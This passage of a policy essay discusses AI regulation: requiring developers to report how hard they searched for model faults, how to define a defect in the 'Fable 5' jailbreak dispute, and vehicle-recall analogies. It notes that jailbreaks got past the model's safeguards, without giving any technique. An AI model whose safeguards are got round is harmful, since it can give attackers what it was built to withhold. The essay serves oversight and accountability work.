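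A worse possibility is that developers search less for faults. The company that looks hardest will have the longest list, and its competitors can quote from it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that corrections can hurt a company's reputation, finances and legal position, and that a company which withdraws a model as a precaution may fall behind less careful rivals. A seven-day reporting deadline could discourage searching further if it runs only from when the company learns of a fault.

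Emissions law punishes carmakers for leaving a device off the list, which is fair because they designed the device. An AI developer can't list a behaviour it has never seen, so its duty would have to cover the search itself. The rules would set a minimum effort and require the developer to publish its methods, the number of attempts and the conditions it tried. Readers could then tell whether a short list followed a million attempts or a hundred. Regulators could also penalise a developer for omitting a behaviour its staff had noticed, and accept reports of behaviours found by outsiders.

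### What would count as a defect?

Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to describe the severity of a jailbreak, and jailbreaks are a fairly narrow category. In the Fable 5 dispute, whether the model was defective depends on how a defect is defined. Anthropic's tests suggest that it was not defective if a defect means giving attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. But if a defect means that a safeguard fails to block something it was meant to block, Fable 5 was defective, and so is probably every other model with safeguards. Anthropic argued that suspending models on that basis would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

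An inventory can list a behaviour before anyone decides whether it is a defect, but a recall has to wait for that decision. US vehicle law began with a broad phrase, "unreasonable risk", and regulators and courts defined it case by case. AI regulators could do the same, but they would have to publish their reasons, which the Commerce Department didn't do in June. Companies that build on a model can set their own limits without waiting for regulators. An emergency helpline, for example, could decide that one answer in 1,000 in the wrong language is too many and write that limit into its contract with the host.
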